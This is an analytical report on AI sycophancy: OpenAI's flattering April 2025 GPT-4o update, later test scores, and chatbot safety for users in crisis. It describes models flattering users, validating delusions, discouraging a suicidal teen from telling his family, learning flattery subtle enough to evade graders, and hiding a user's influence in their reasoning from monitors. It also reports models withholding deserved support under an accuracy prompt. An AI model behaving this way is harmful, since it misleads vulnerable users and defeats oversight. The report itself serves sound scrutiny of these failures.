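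The version that staff called HH clearly won the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The last check was the "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Published accounts differ on what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The *Times* reported that the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and over-the-top in validating users, and that three employees recalled the team setting up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

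Both versions could be literally true if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack but left it out of their formal report. The employees were speaking in hindsight, and some had asked for anonymity. But OpenAI itself acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so its managers probably had a more useful warning than "slightly off".

OpenAI launched HH because users in the trial liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers presumably feel uneasy about some versions that turn out fine, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often that happens. Still, a short delay to investigate the testers' doubts would have done the company little harm, and the public tests it needed already existed.

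The decision also fitted how OpenAI had come to judge its product. Nick Turley, who became the head of ChatGPT, told the *Times* that in early 2023 the company started tracking how often people used it, and that some colleagues had found this controversial. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. A spokesperson defended the practice by saying that people come back when ChatGPT is useful. This is true of many users, but flattery also brings people back, and the share who return doesn't show which of the two reasons applies.

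OpenAI had accepted user preference as a good enough reason to release a model before HH, so HH was not a sudden lapse. In August 2024, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-4o that users "tend to prefer", and said in the release notes that it couldn't yet specify exactly how the model's answers differed.

### The replacement was sycophantic too

The rollback restored GG, the version OpenAI had released in late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", which was presumably true compared with HH. But while the company was dealing with HH, Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

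The rollback ended the worst flattery within days, but it returned hundreds of millions of people to a version that Altman thought was too sycophantic. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The trouble had also started before HH, which was available for only a few days. In March, Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar". Adam Raine, a California teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI over his suicide, also began discussing suicide with ChatGPT that month.

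### Earlier warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had been discussing the emotional effects of chatbots for about five years. In 2020 its customers included Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to give people artificial friends. Many users fell in love with theirs. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, some wrote in distress that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal feelings.

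Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some employees thought letting Replika use the technology was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

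Bing's "Sydney" episode in 2023 started another discussion at OpenAI, about how badly behaved models might manipulate people. Then in autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. But it was a good reason not to treat daily return visits as a sign that users were doing well.

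Researchers had identified the training problem too. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) warned of "sycophant" models that pursue human approval above everything else. Anthropic began testing its model Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before releasing it to the public.

Having a test for sycophancy didn't solve the problem for Anthropic. When Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked there, challenged an early Claude model about its answers in 2023, it wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of the questions. A similar test might not have stopped OpenAI from releasing HH either, but it would have given managers a measurement to weigh against the A/B results, instead of only the testers' impressions.

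### What OpenAI disclosed and what it left out

OpenAI's postmortem is still one of the better ones in the industry. OpenAI named the reward signal it had added, described each stage of its review, and revealed which tests could stop a launch. It admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy and that it had released the update despite its testers' doubts. Such admissions are rare because critics and opposing lawyers can use them. Microsoft had disclosed much less about Bing.

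OpenAI was less open about the incentives behind the launch. It said that A/B tests measure "usage patterns", among other things, but not that HH had won partly because of return visits. It also didn't disclose that the restored version was sycophantic too. Georgetown Law lists other questions the company left unanswered, including who approved the update, what score it needed to pass, and whether anyone told users that the model they had been talking to might have validated their doubts or encouraged impulsive actions.

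The system prompt may have contributed to the problem. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on model design at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update's original system prompt had "unintended behavior effects". In the postmortem, OpenAI mentioned the system prompt only as part of the fix. If McLaughlin was right, some of the flattery came from instructions that OpenAI could rewrite in minutes, and outsiders can't tell how much of the rest needed retraining to fix.

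OpenAI also hasn't made clear how new its use of thumbs ratings was. In the postmortem, it called them an additional signal, and Willison was surprised that the company apparently hadn't used them this way before. Yet in its first explanation, OpenAI had described them as a regular part of how it teaches its models. It may have used them less directly before, such as to choose training examples.

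A later *Wall Street Journal* article, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), suggests that OpenAI already depended heavily on user approval. In passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes, people involved in the training describe a method known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

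If this is right, the thumbs signal further rewarded approval in a model that had already been trained on a good deal of it. That would help explain why GG was sycophantic before HH existed. It also makes the error look less like an unlucky combination of changes in one update and more like a policy that OpenAI had followed for some time.

Georgetown Law also notes that many safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 and cites a press report that the company had cut the time for safety testing. Either change could have made a hasty launch more likely, but there is no direct evidence that either affected this one.

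### The promises

In the postmortem of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

1. Add tests for sycophancy to the process for releasing models.
2. Explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, weighing both measurements and testers' impressions.
3. Treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as launch-blocking, even if the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
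4. Let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before launch.
5. Give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, and be critical of metrics that conflict with it.
6. Improve its offline tests and A/B tests.
7. Test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec.
8. Announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, including subtle ones.
9. Explain known limitations when announcing incremental updates.
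10. Make people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a more meaningful part of its safety work.

In its first explanation, OpenAI had also promised to:

11. Give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.
12. Refine its core training techniques and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy.
13. Build more guardrails to increase honesty and transparency.
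14. Expand its tests to find problems other than sycophancy.
15. Let users choose among several default personalities and adjust ChatGPT's behaviour with real-time feedback.
16. Explore ways to give the wider public a say in ChatGPT's default behaviour.

Some of these are easy to check. Anyone can read the release notes to see whether OpenAI announces its updates and their limitations (8 and 9), and published scores can show whether it tests for sycophancy (1). The promise to block launches over bad behaviour (3) is the most demanding, and the best evidence for it is a cancelled release. Kanchwala reported one in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on safety evaluations. Outsiders can hardly judge whether managers now listen more to their testers (5), unless someone inside OpenAI describes a disagreement.

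OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on user approval. The closest it came was a commitment to favour long-term satisfaction (11), which would help only if people eventually tire of flattery. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

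## Did flattery decline in later models?

Flattery almost certainly became less common when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. It's harder to say whether it has kept declining, partly because OpenAI's later safety documents are mostly about other faults and researchers disagree about what counts as flattery. Many ChatGPT users also wanted the old model back, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to them.

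### OpenAI's scores for GPT-5

OpenAI's first remedy for sycophancy in April 2025 was to edit the system prompt, which the company later acknowledged has less effect than changing post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a change to post-training. OpenAI took conversations that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, scored the model's answers for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal.

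OpenAI didn't have to stop rewarding user approval to reduce flattery. In the illustrative example of the April update, the flattering answer beat the frank one by 0.72 to 0.68 with approval weighted at 40%. A sycophancy penalty of more than 0.04 would put the frank answer back ahead, even if approval kept the same weight.

One of OpenAI's two measurements of flattery was an offline test, which used messages that resembled ordinary traffic and could draw a bad answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model that replaced it scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model scored 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI didn't explain the scale, so a score of 0.145 may not mean that 14.5% of answers were flattering.

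The company also measured sycophancy in a random sample of answers from real conversations. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users. The company didn't publish GPT-4o's rate, so these figures don't show how often GPT-5's answers were still sycophantic.

The two measurements support each other. The fast model's offline score fell by 64%, close to the live figures, although the offline messages were harder than ordinary conversation. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o, not the notorious April version, so an unusually bad starting point doesn't explain the improvement.

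The main weakness is that OpenAI trained the model on a sycophancy score and then tested it with one, without disclosing whether the same grader produced both. A grader can only penalise the flattery it detects, and *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, raises the worry that a model trained this way will learn to flatter more subtly. It compares this to people learning to hide their flattery when others dislike it, but still counts the change as a large improvement in the short term.

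Measured flattery could fall much more than actual flattery if training makes some answers too subtle for the grader to detect. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model gives 100 flattering answers and the grader detects 80. Training makes 40 of those 80 honest and another 30 too subtle to detect. The grader now detects 10, a drop of 88%, but the model still gives 60 flattering answers, a drop of 40%.

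### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some mourned the old one as a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The protest is some evidence that the model's manner had changed, because these users judged it without access to OpenAI's grader. But their complaint about lost warmth doesn't by itself show that flattery declined, because a chatbot can be warm without being dishonest.

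GPT-4o, the model OpenAI brought back, scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy on the company's own offline evaluation as the model it had just launched. As in the April decision, users' preferences outweighed a known fault. One reasonable defence is that subscribers now had to choose GPT-4o, whereas everyone received the new version by default in April. But the menu showed subscribers the models' names and not their sycophancy scores, and an agreeable chatbot may be worst for the people most attached to it.

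OpenAI also adjusted GPT-5. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes its announcement that GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality. This was an improvement on April because the company had tested for sycophancy and announced a subtle change, as promised. However, it gave no figures, and the user who started the thread complained that "Great question!" was appearing in answers where it hadn't before.

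According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One accompanying goal was to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Experiments suggest that flattery would help with a target like this. In work released in 2025 with 1,604 participants, Myra Cheng and colleagues had some people discuss personal conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a more candid one. Those who got the flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the chatbot more, and were more willing to use it again. A company that tracks return visits would see this benefit in its data, but not its users'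 reduced willingness to repair their relationships.

In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer by default, and some users found it overfamiliar. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* cites users who thought ChatGPT's flattery was as bad as ever, but the reporter got a different result in five tests. Such disagreements are hard to settle because five tests are very few, and most users also form their opinions from only a few conversations.

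OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could mean several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

### Is OpenAI training on approval again?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it was using user approval to train at least one part of ChatGPT, a new router that decides which model should answer each message. OpenAI trained the router continuously on several signals, including how often users preferred an answer, when they switched models by hand, and whether answers were correct.

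A chatbot's router can learn to send each message to whichever model people like better. If people prefer the more agreeable of two models, the chatbot as a whole becomes more agreeable, even though neither model has changed. Testing each model separately for sycophancy would not detect this.

Altman's "code red" of December 2025 suggests that OpenAI meant to rely more on signals from users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists information from users among the model's training data, along with public data and material from partners and human trainers. It doesn't specify how much weight users' ratings carry, so outsiders can't tell whether thumbs-up ratings became a direct reward again.

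By late 2026, some of the complaints about OpenAI's models were nearly the opposite of those about GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. Mowshowitz also thought it was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which would mean it had learned to please graders instead of users.

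At the launch, Altman wrote that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases. A model can become nicer to work with by understanding requests better or by praising users, and users are likely to rate it higher for both.

### Several faults with one name

People disagree about whether flattery has declined partly because the word can mean different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests of sycophancy, each measuring a different behaviour. An invented example shows how much they differ. A man skips his sister's wedding to watch a football final, then discusses it with a chatbot.

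A user asks a chatbot how long the drive to a wedding would have taken, and it correctly answers four hours. When he insists that it was two, the chatbot agrees. To test for this fault, researchers ask a model a factual question and then object to its answer in four increasingly forceful ways, from a bare contradiction to an argument backed by a citation. The score is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.

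Next he describes his political beliefs and asks whether the state should subsidise weddings, and the chatbot takes the side someone with his beliefs would take. Researchers test for this kind of sycophancy by giving the model a user's background and convictions, then asking it to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. Often neither position is simply correct, so they check whether the model's choice matches the user's views.

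Finally he asks whether he treated his sister badly, and the chatbot praises him for putting his own needs first. Researchers call this social sycophancy. The chatbot told him what he wanted to hear, though it made no false factual claim and endorsed no political view.

A model could keep its answer about the driving time under pressure and still reassure him about his sister. Its maker could then truthfully report that it resists pressure, while a journalist who asks it about family quarrels finds that it flatters.

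The definitions can even conflict. A model that never changes its answers scores perfectly on a measure of how often it abandons correct ones, though it also rejects valid corrections. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) would count that behavior as sycophancy, because its working definition includes refusing to self-correct. That definition is very broad and also covers excessive emotional validation and presenting uncertain claims as facts.

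### What OpenAI measures now

Readers can't track the 2025 score through OpenAI's recent system cards. Neither the May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant nor the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a sycophancy section. The alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics such as whether the model gets around restrictions or misreports its work, but includes no test of flattery.

There may be an innocent reason. OpenAI retires tests when its models do so well that the results are no longer very informative, and the sycophancy scores were already low in 2025. It may also still run the test privately, as it did for the warmer version of GPT-5. But OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, and outsiders have little to check if it doesn't publish the results.

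OpenAI has published overall rates of compliance with its Model Spec, which includes an instruction not to flatter users. These rates are only partial evidence about flattery, because the tests behind them, called Model Spec Evals, also cover personality and tone.

| Model | Overall compliance with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
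| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The large improvement came with GPT-5, which is consistent with the sycophancy scores, and the overall rate has changed little since. But that rate can stay level even if flattery rises, as long as some other fault falls.

OpenAI has also developed a method that could measure flattery very well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted the last answer, and had an unreleased model write a new one. A grading model then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Models commonly identify safety tests as tests, but they rarely do so with this method.

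None of the 20 categories is sycophancy. The closest are encouraging delusions and encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. These are among the most harmful results of flattery, but they don't cover ordinary flattery, such as praise for a bad business plan. The broad definition in *From Preference Data to Personalization* would also include a third category, presenting uncertain information as certain. There has been little progress on this narrow part of the problem. Williams and colleagues found it in 247 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, compared with 244 from GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI's simulation predicted a rate 10% below GPT-5.5's.

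Another set of tests in the GPT-5.6 card bears on the worry about subtler flattery. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI checks whether a second model can detect various problems by reading it. In one test, a user suggests an answer to a moral question, and the second model tries to tell whether the suggestion swayed the first. GPT-5.5 often acknowledged the user's influence in its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol more often discussed only the moral question, which made it harder for the second model to detect when the suggestion had swayed the answer.

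In a similar test with patients who suggested their own diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Sol instead mentioned the patient's opinion more often. OpenAI was studying how easy these models are to monitor, not how often they give in to users. The results show that a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal flattery, but they don't show a general move towards concealing it.

### Tests by outsiders and competitors

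Cheng and colleagues had also created the best-known test of social sycophancy, ELEPHANT, in 2025. They gave 11 models requests for personal advice, including posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and compared the models' answers with human answers. The models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. When the researchers presented a moral conflict from each side in turn, the models told both parties in 48% of cases that they weren't in the wrong.

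Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a sensible friend, which weakens the comparison with humans. The two-sided test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how strict an ideal judge would be. A chatbot that tells both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong is responding to who is asking.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for sycophancy, cooperation with misuse, and sabotage. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved most robustly overall. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model, including its own, except o3. The tests took place too early to include GPT-5, so they help establish how common sycophancy was in older models but don't show whether the fix worked.

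In December 2025, Anthropic reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 had a few months earlier. The scores came from automated audits, in which one AI model plays a user over many turns and another scores the conversation. The new models also did better than the other leading models Anthropic tested on the sycophancy measure in Petri, its public tool for this kind of audit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other developers can run Petri themselves.

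The results were worse on a harder test, in which Anthropic had its new models continue real conversations where older Claude models had already behaved badly. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time. Anthropic explained that it had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. It had therefore accepted some sycophancy in exchange for a more pleasant manner, a tradeoff OpenAI also faces.

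More recent comparisons still find large differences between companies. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated ten models on how much they validated users who described conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were in the middle, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the highest. The models flattered users more about conflicts in their personal lives than about conflicts at work. A test that used only workplace conflicts would therefore tend to understate how much a chatbot flatters users about their personal lives.

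### What it costs to remove flattery

*FIGS* (2026) compares eight models, including the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. In 390 scenarios the user invites undeserved flattery, and in 110 the user deserves support, so a model that criticises everyone also fails.

GPT-6 Astra flattered in 27.4% of the first group of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. When the researchers added a system prompt instruction to put accuracy first, these rates fell to 3.1% and 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's drop of 24.3 percentage points was the smallest among the eight models, so every model must have flattered in at least 24.3% of these scenarios without the instruction. Because the scenarios invite flattery, the rates are much higher than they would be in everyday use and aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.052 for GPT-5. Still, no developer in the comparison had eliminated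 the fault by September 2026.

Of the failures that the graders cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, as did 99% of the most severe ones. A test that stops after one answer would miss nearly all of them, and so would trying a new chatbot with a few short questions.

The accuracy instruction also made models withhold support from people who deserved it. The increase was statistically significant for five of the eight.

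| Model | Deserved support withheld, ordinary prompt | With the accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |

Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's company xAI, often made both mistakes even with the ordinary prompt, so a model can be both harsh and sycophantic. Such a model lacks the judgement to tell the two kinds of user apart, and a general instruction to be tougher doesn't provide it.

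Whether the instruction is worth adding depends on how often people invite undeserved praise. Suppose a share *p* of the relevant conversations do so and the rest call for deserved support. For GPT-6 Astra, the instruction prevents 24.3 failures per hundred conversations of the first kind and causes 14.6 per hundred of the second. It reduces total failures when 24.3*p* > 14.6(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 38%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the threshold is about 39%.

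But this treats all failures as equally bad. With the accuracy instruction, 93% of the remaining flattery was mild, while about half of the failures to give deserved support were severe. If those failures count twice as much as flattery, the threshold for GPT-6 Astra rises to about 55%. In *FIGS*, 78% of the scenarios invite flattery, so the accuracy instruction probably looks better there than it would in ordinary use.

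## Did chatbots become safer for users in distress?

OpenAI's chatbots handle open talk of suicide or delusions better than they did in early 2025, according to both the company's tests and outside ones. They are less reliable when the danger emerges gradually over a long conversation. Progress also hasn't been steady, since GPT-5.5 did much worse on some of OpenAI's tests than the model before it. Sycophancy matters more in these conversations than in most, because agreeing with a delusion can make an illness worse.

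### Allegations and findings

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, filed an early lawsuit against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. She sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that he had become dependent on one of the company's chatbots. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This was a stronger measure than a patch, because it withdrew those conversations from the users the company was most worried about. Garcia and the company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested the allegations.

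In August 2025 Maria and Matt Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that he had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. When he talked about suicide, it periodically suggested a crisis line, so the safeguard worked some of the time, but it also discouraged him from telling his family.

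The same *New York Times* investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The cases are good evidence that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, but they don't show how often it did so or how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

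OpenAI didn't know the scale of the problem either. In early 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

### How many people are affected

That October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group was about 560,000 people and the other two were about 1.2 million each, with some overlap between the groups.

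These people showed signs of distress, but ChatGPT did not necessarily cause it. The estimates are also uncertain, because even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector finds 90 of those 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

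The true risk could also be higher than the estimates suggest. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking are among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation, and that they may make up 5–15% of the population. Many of them may show no obvious signs until something encourages such thinking. Georgetown Law (2025) objected that OpenAI hadn't described its method in detail or committed to updating the figures regularly.

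### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, after the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer, but didn't explain how.

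Several things could make a chatbot less safe in long conversations. After hundreds of intimate messages, a model is likely to produce another, as happened with Bing's quarrels. This fits the drift that Lu and colleagues saw in emotional conversations. A model trained mostly on short conversations may also be poorly prepared for long ones. The warning signs may also be spread over many messages that each look harmless, so a filter that checks one message at a time will miss them.

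Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards didn't weaken. If a model answers safely 99% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, the chance of no failure is about 90% over 10 answers (0.99¹⁰) but only about 13% over 200. A model that is safe enough for someone with one question may therefore be unsafe for someone who talks to it for hours every day.

Microsoft had capped the length of Bing chats because the chatbot had trouble with long ones. OpenAI instead reminded users to take breaks. Reminders are weaker than a cap, but a cap could cut off someone in crisis.

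### Did the lawsuits come first?

OpenAI made some changes before the Raine lawsuit and others after it.

| Change | Date | Before or after the Raine lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | 4 August 2025 | Before |
| GPT-5, which validated users less | August 2025 | Before |
| Parental controls and alerts | September 2025 | After |
| GPT-5 update for users in distress | 3 October 2025 | After, but some of the work came before |
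| Searches for talk of suicide and self-harm | By November 2025 | Unclear |
| Automatic under-18 mode based on predicted age | January 2026 | After |
| Safety notes carried between conversations | May 2026 | After |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | After, and two months after Florida sued |

OpenAI's own review clearly came first for the break reminders, which the company announced in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), three weeks before its August statement. OpenAI also admitted there that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and said that more than 90 doctors had helped it develop ways to grade long conversations.

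The lawsuit probably mattered more for the parental controls. OpenAI announced them in its August statement, which it published earlier than planned because of "recent heartbreaking cases". A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it promised that within a month parents would be able to link their account to their teenager's and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. It met that deadline. OpenAI wrote that it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year, but outsiders can't check how much progress it had made.

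The order of events doesn't prove what caused a change. A company may act early because it expects a lawsuit or, after being sued, finish work it would have done anyway. Even the changes made before the lawsuit came late. Altman had received worrying emails from users in March, and Adam Raine died in April, almost four months before the first break reminder.

### What the October update achieved

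OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory answers in real conversations by 65–80%, depending on the topic. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on deliberately hard test conversations. On those involving delusions, psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% with the August version of GPT-5 to 93% with the update. On emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, the share rose from 51% to 98%. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, before these tests existed, it had described the model as an improvement in both areas.

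The jump in scores probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the older version's low score. Psychiatrists and psychologists recruited by OpenAI compared more than 1,800 answers and found a smaller but still substantial difference. They judged 39–52% fewer answers undesirable from the new model than from GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o should have been weaker than the August version. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which shows how hard it is to define a good answer.

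OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This may matter more than the update itself because it changes how OpenAI routinely tests its models.

### From single replies to simulated conversations

OpenAI's standard tests grade only the model's last reply in a conversation. If the earlier messages are fixed, the tests don't measure how the model responds after its own bad reply has made the situation worse.

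By May 2026, OpenAI was also testing its models with simulated users that respond to the model's replies and try to draw it into mistakes. For example, a simulated user might say he feels invincible after two nights without sleep. If the model admires his energy, he may sound more excited and start planning a long drive, which makes the next reply harder to get right. OpenAI grades every reply and reports the share that comply with its policies. The GPT-5.6 card gives these scores for successive models.

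| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5% | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 95.3% | 85.6% |

The scores improved up to GPT-5.4, then fell sharply. In the mental health conversations, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 1.5% with GPT-5.4 to 18% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol more than recovered on mental health but had the lowest self-harm score of the five models. OpenAI didn't explain either result. Making these tests standard evidently didn't guarantee that each new model would do at least as well as the last.

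The self-harm results also show why the change in testing mattered. On the older test, which grades only the final reply, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.5%, up from GPT-5.5's 91.7%. If OpenAI had used only that test, it would have missed the weakness in longer conversations.

These conversations are much harder than ordinary use. In a simulation based on real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI predicted that policy-breaking answers about mental health would fall by roughly 40% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 0.02% of answers. The scores for replies also don't show how failures were distributed across conversations. A score of 85.6% could mean one bad reply in most conversations, or bad replies throughout a few.

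GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, did worse on emotional reliance than GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI called the decline "not statistically significant". Chance could plausibly explain the decline, but that doesn't show the two models were equally safe. For example, a fall in acceptable replies from 95 to 90 out of 100 wouldn't be significant, but a fall from 950 to 900 out of 1,000 would be, provided the replies were independent.

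When OpenAI tried GPT-5.5 Instant with real users, it found no increase in undesirable answers on these topics, and it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. OpenAI had also relied on a live trial for the flattering HH version in April 2025. This time it checked for harmful answers, not just whether users liked the model, so it doesn't seem to have made the same error of judgement.

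OpenAI also worked on risks that emerge across several conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that writes short notes when it detects signs of serious danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations for a limited time. In suicide and self-harm tests that spanned several conversations, the share of safe answers rose by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. In long single conversations, it rose by 50% with OpenAI's latest updates. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

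### What outside testers found

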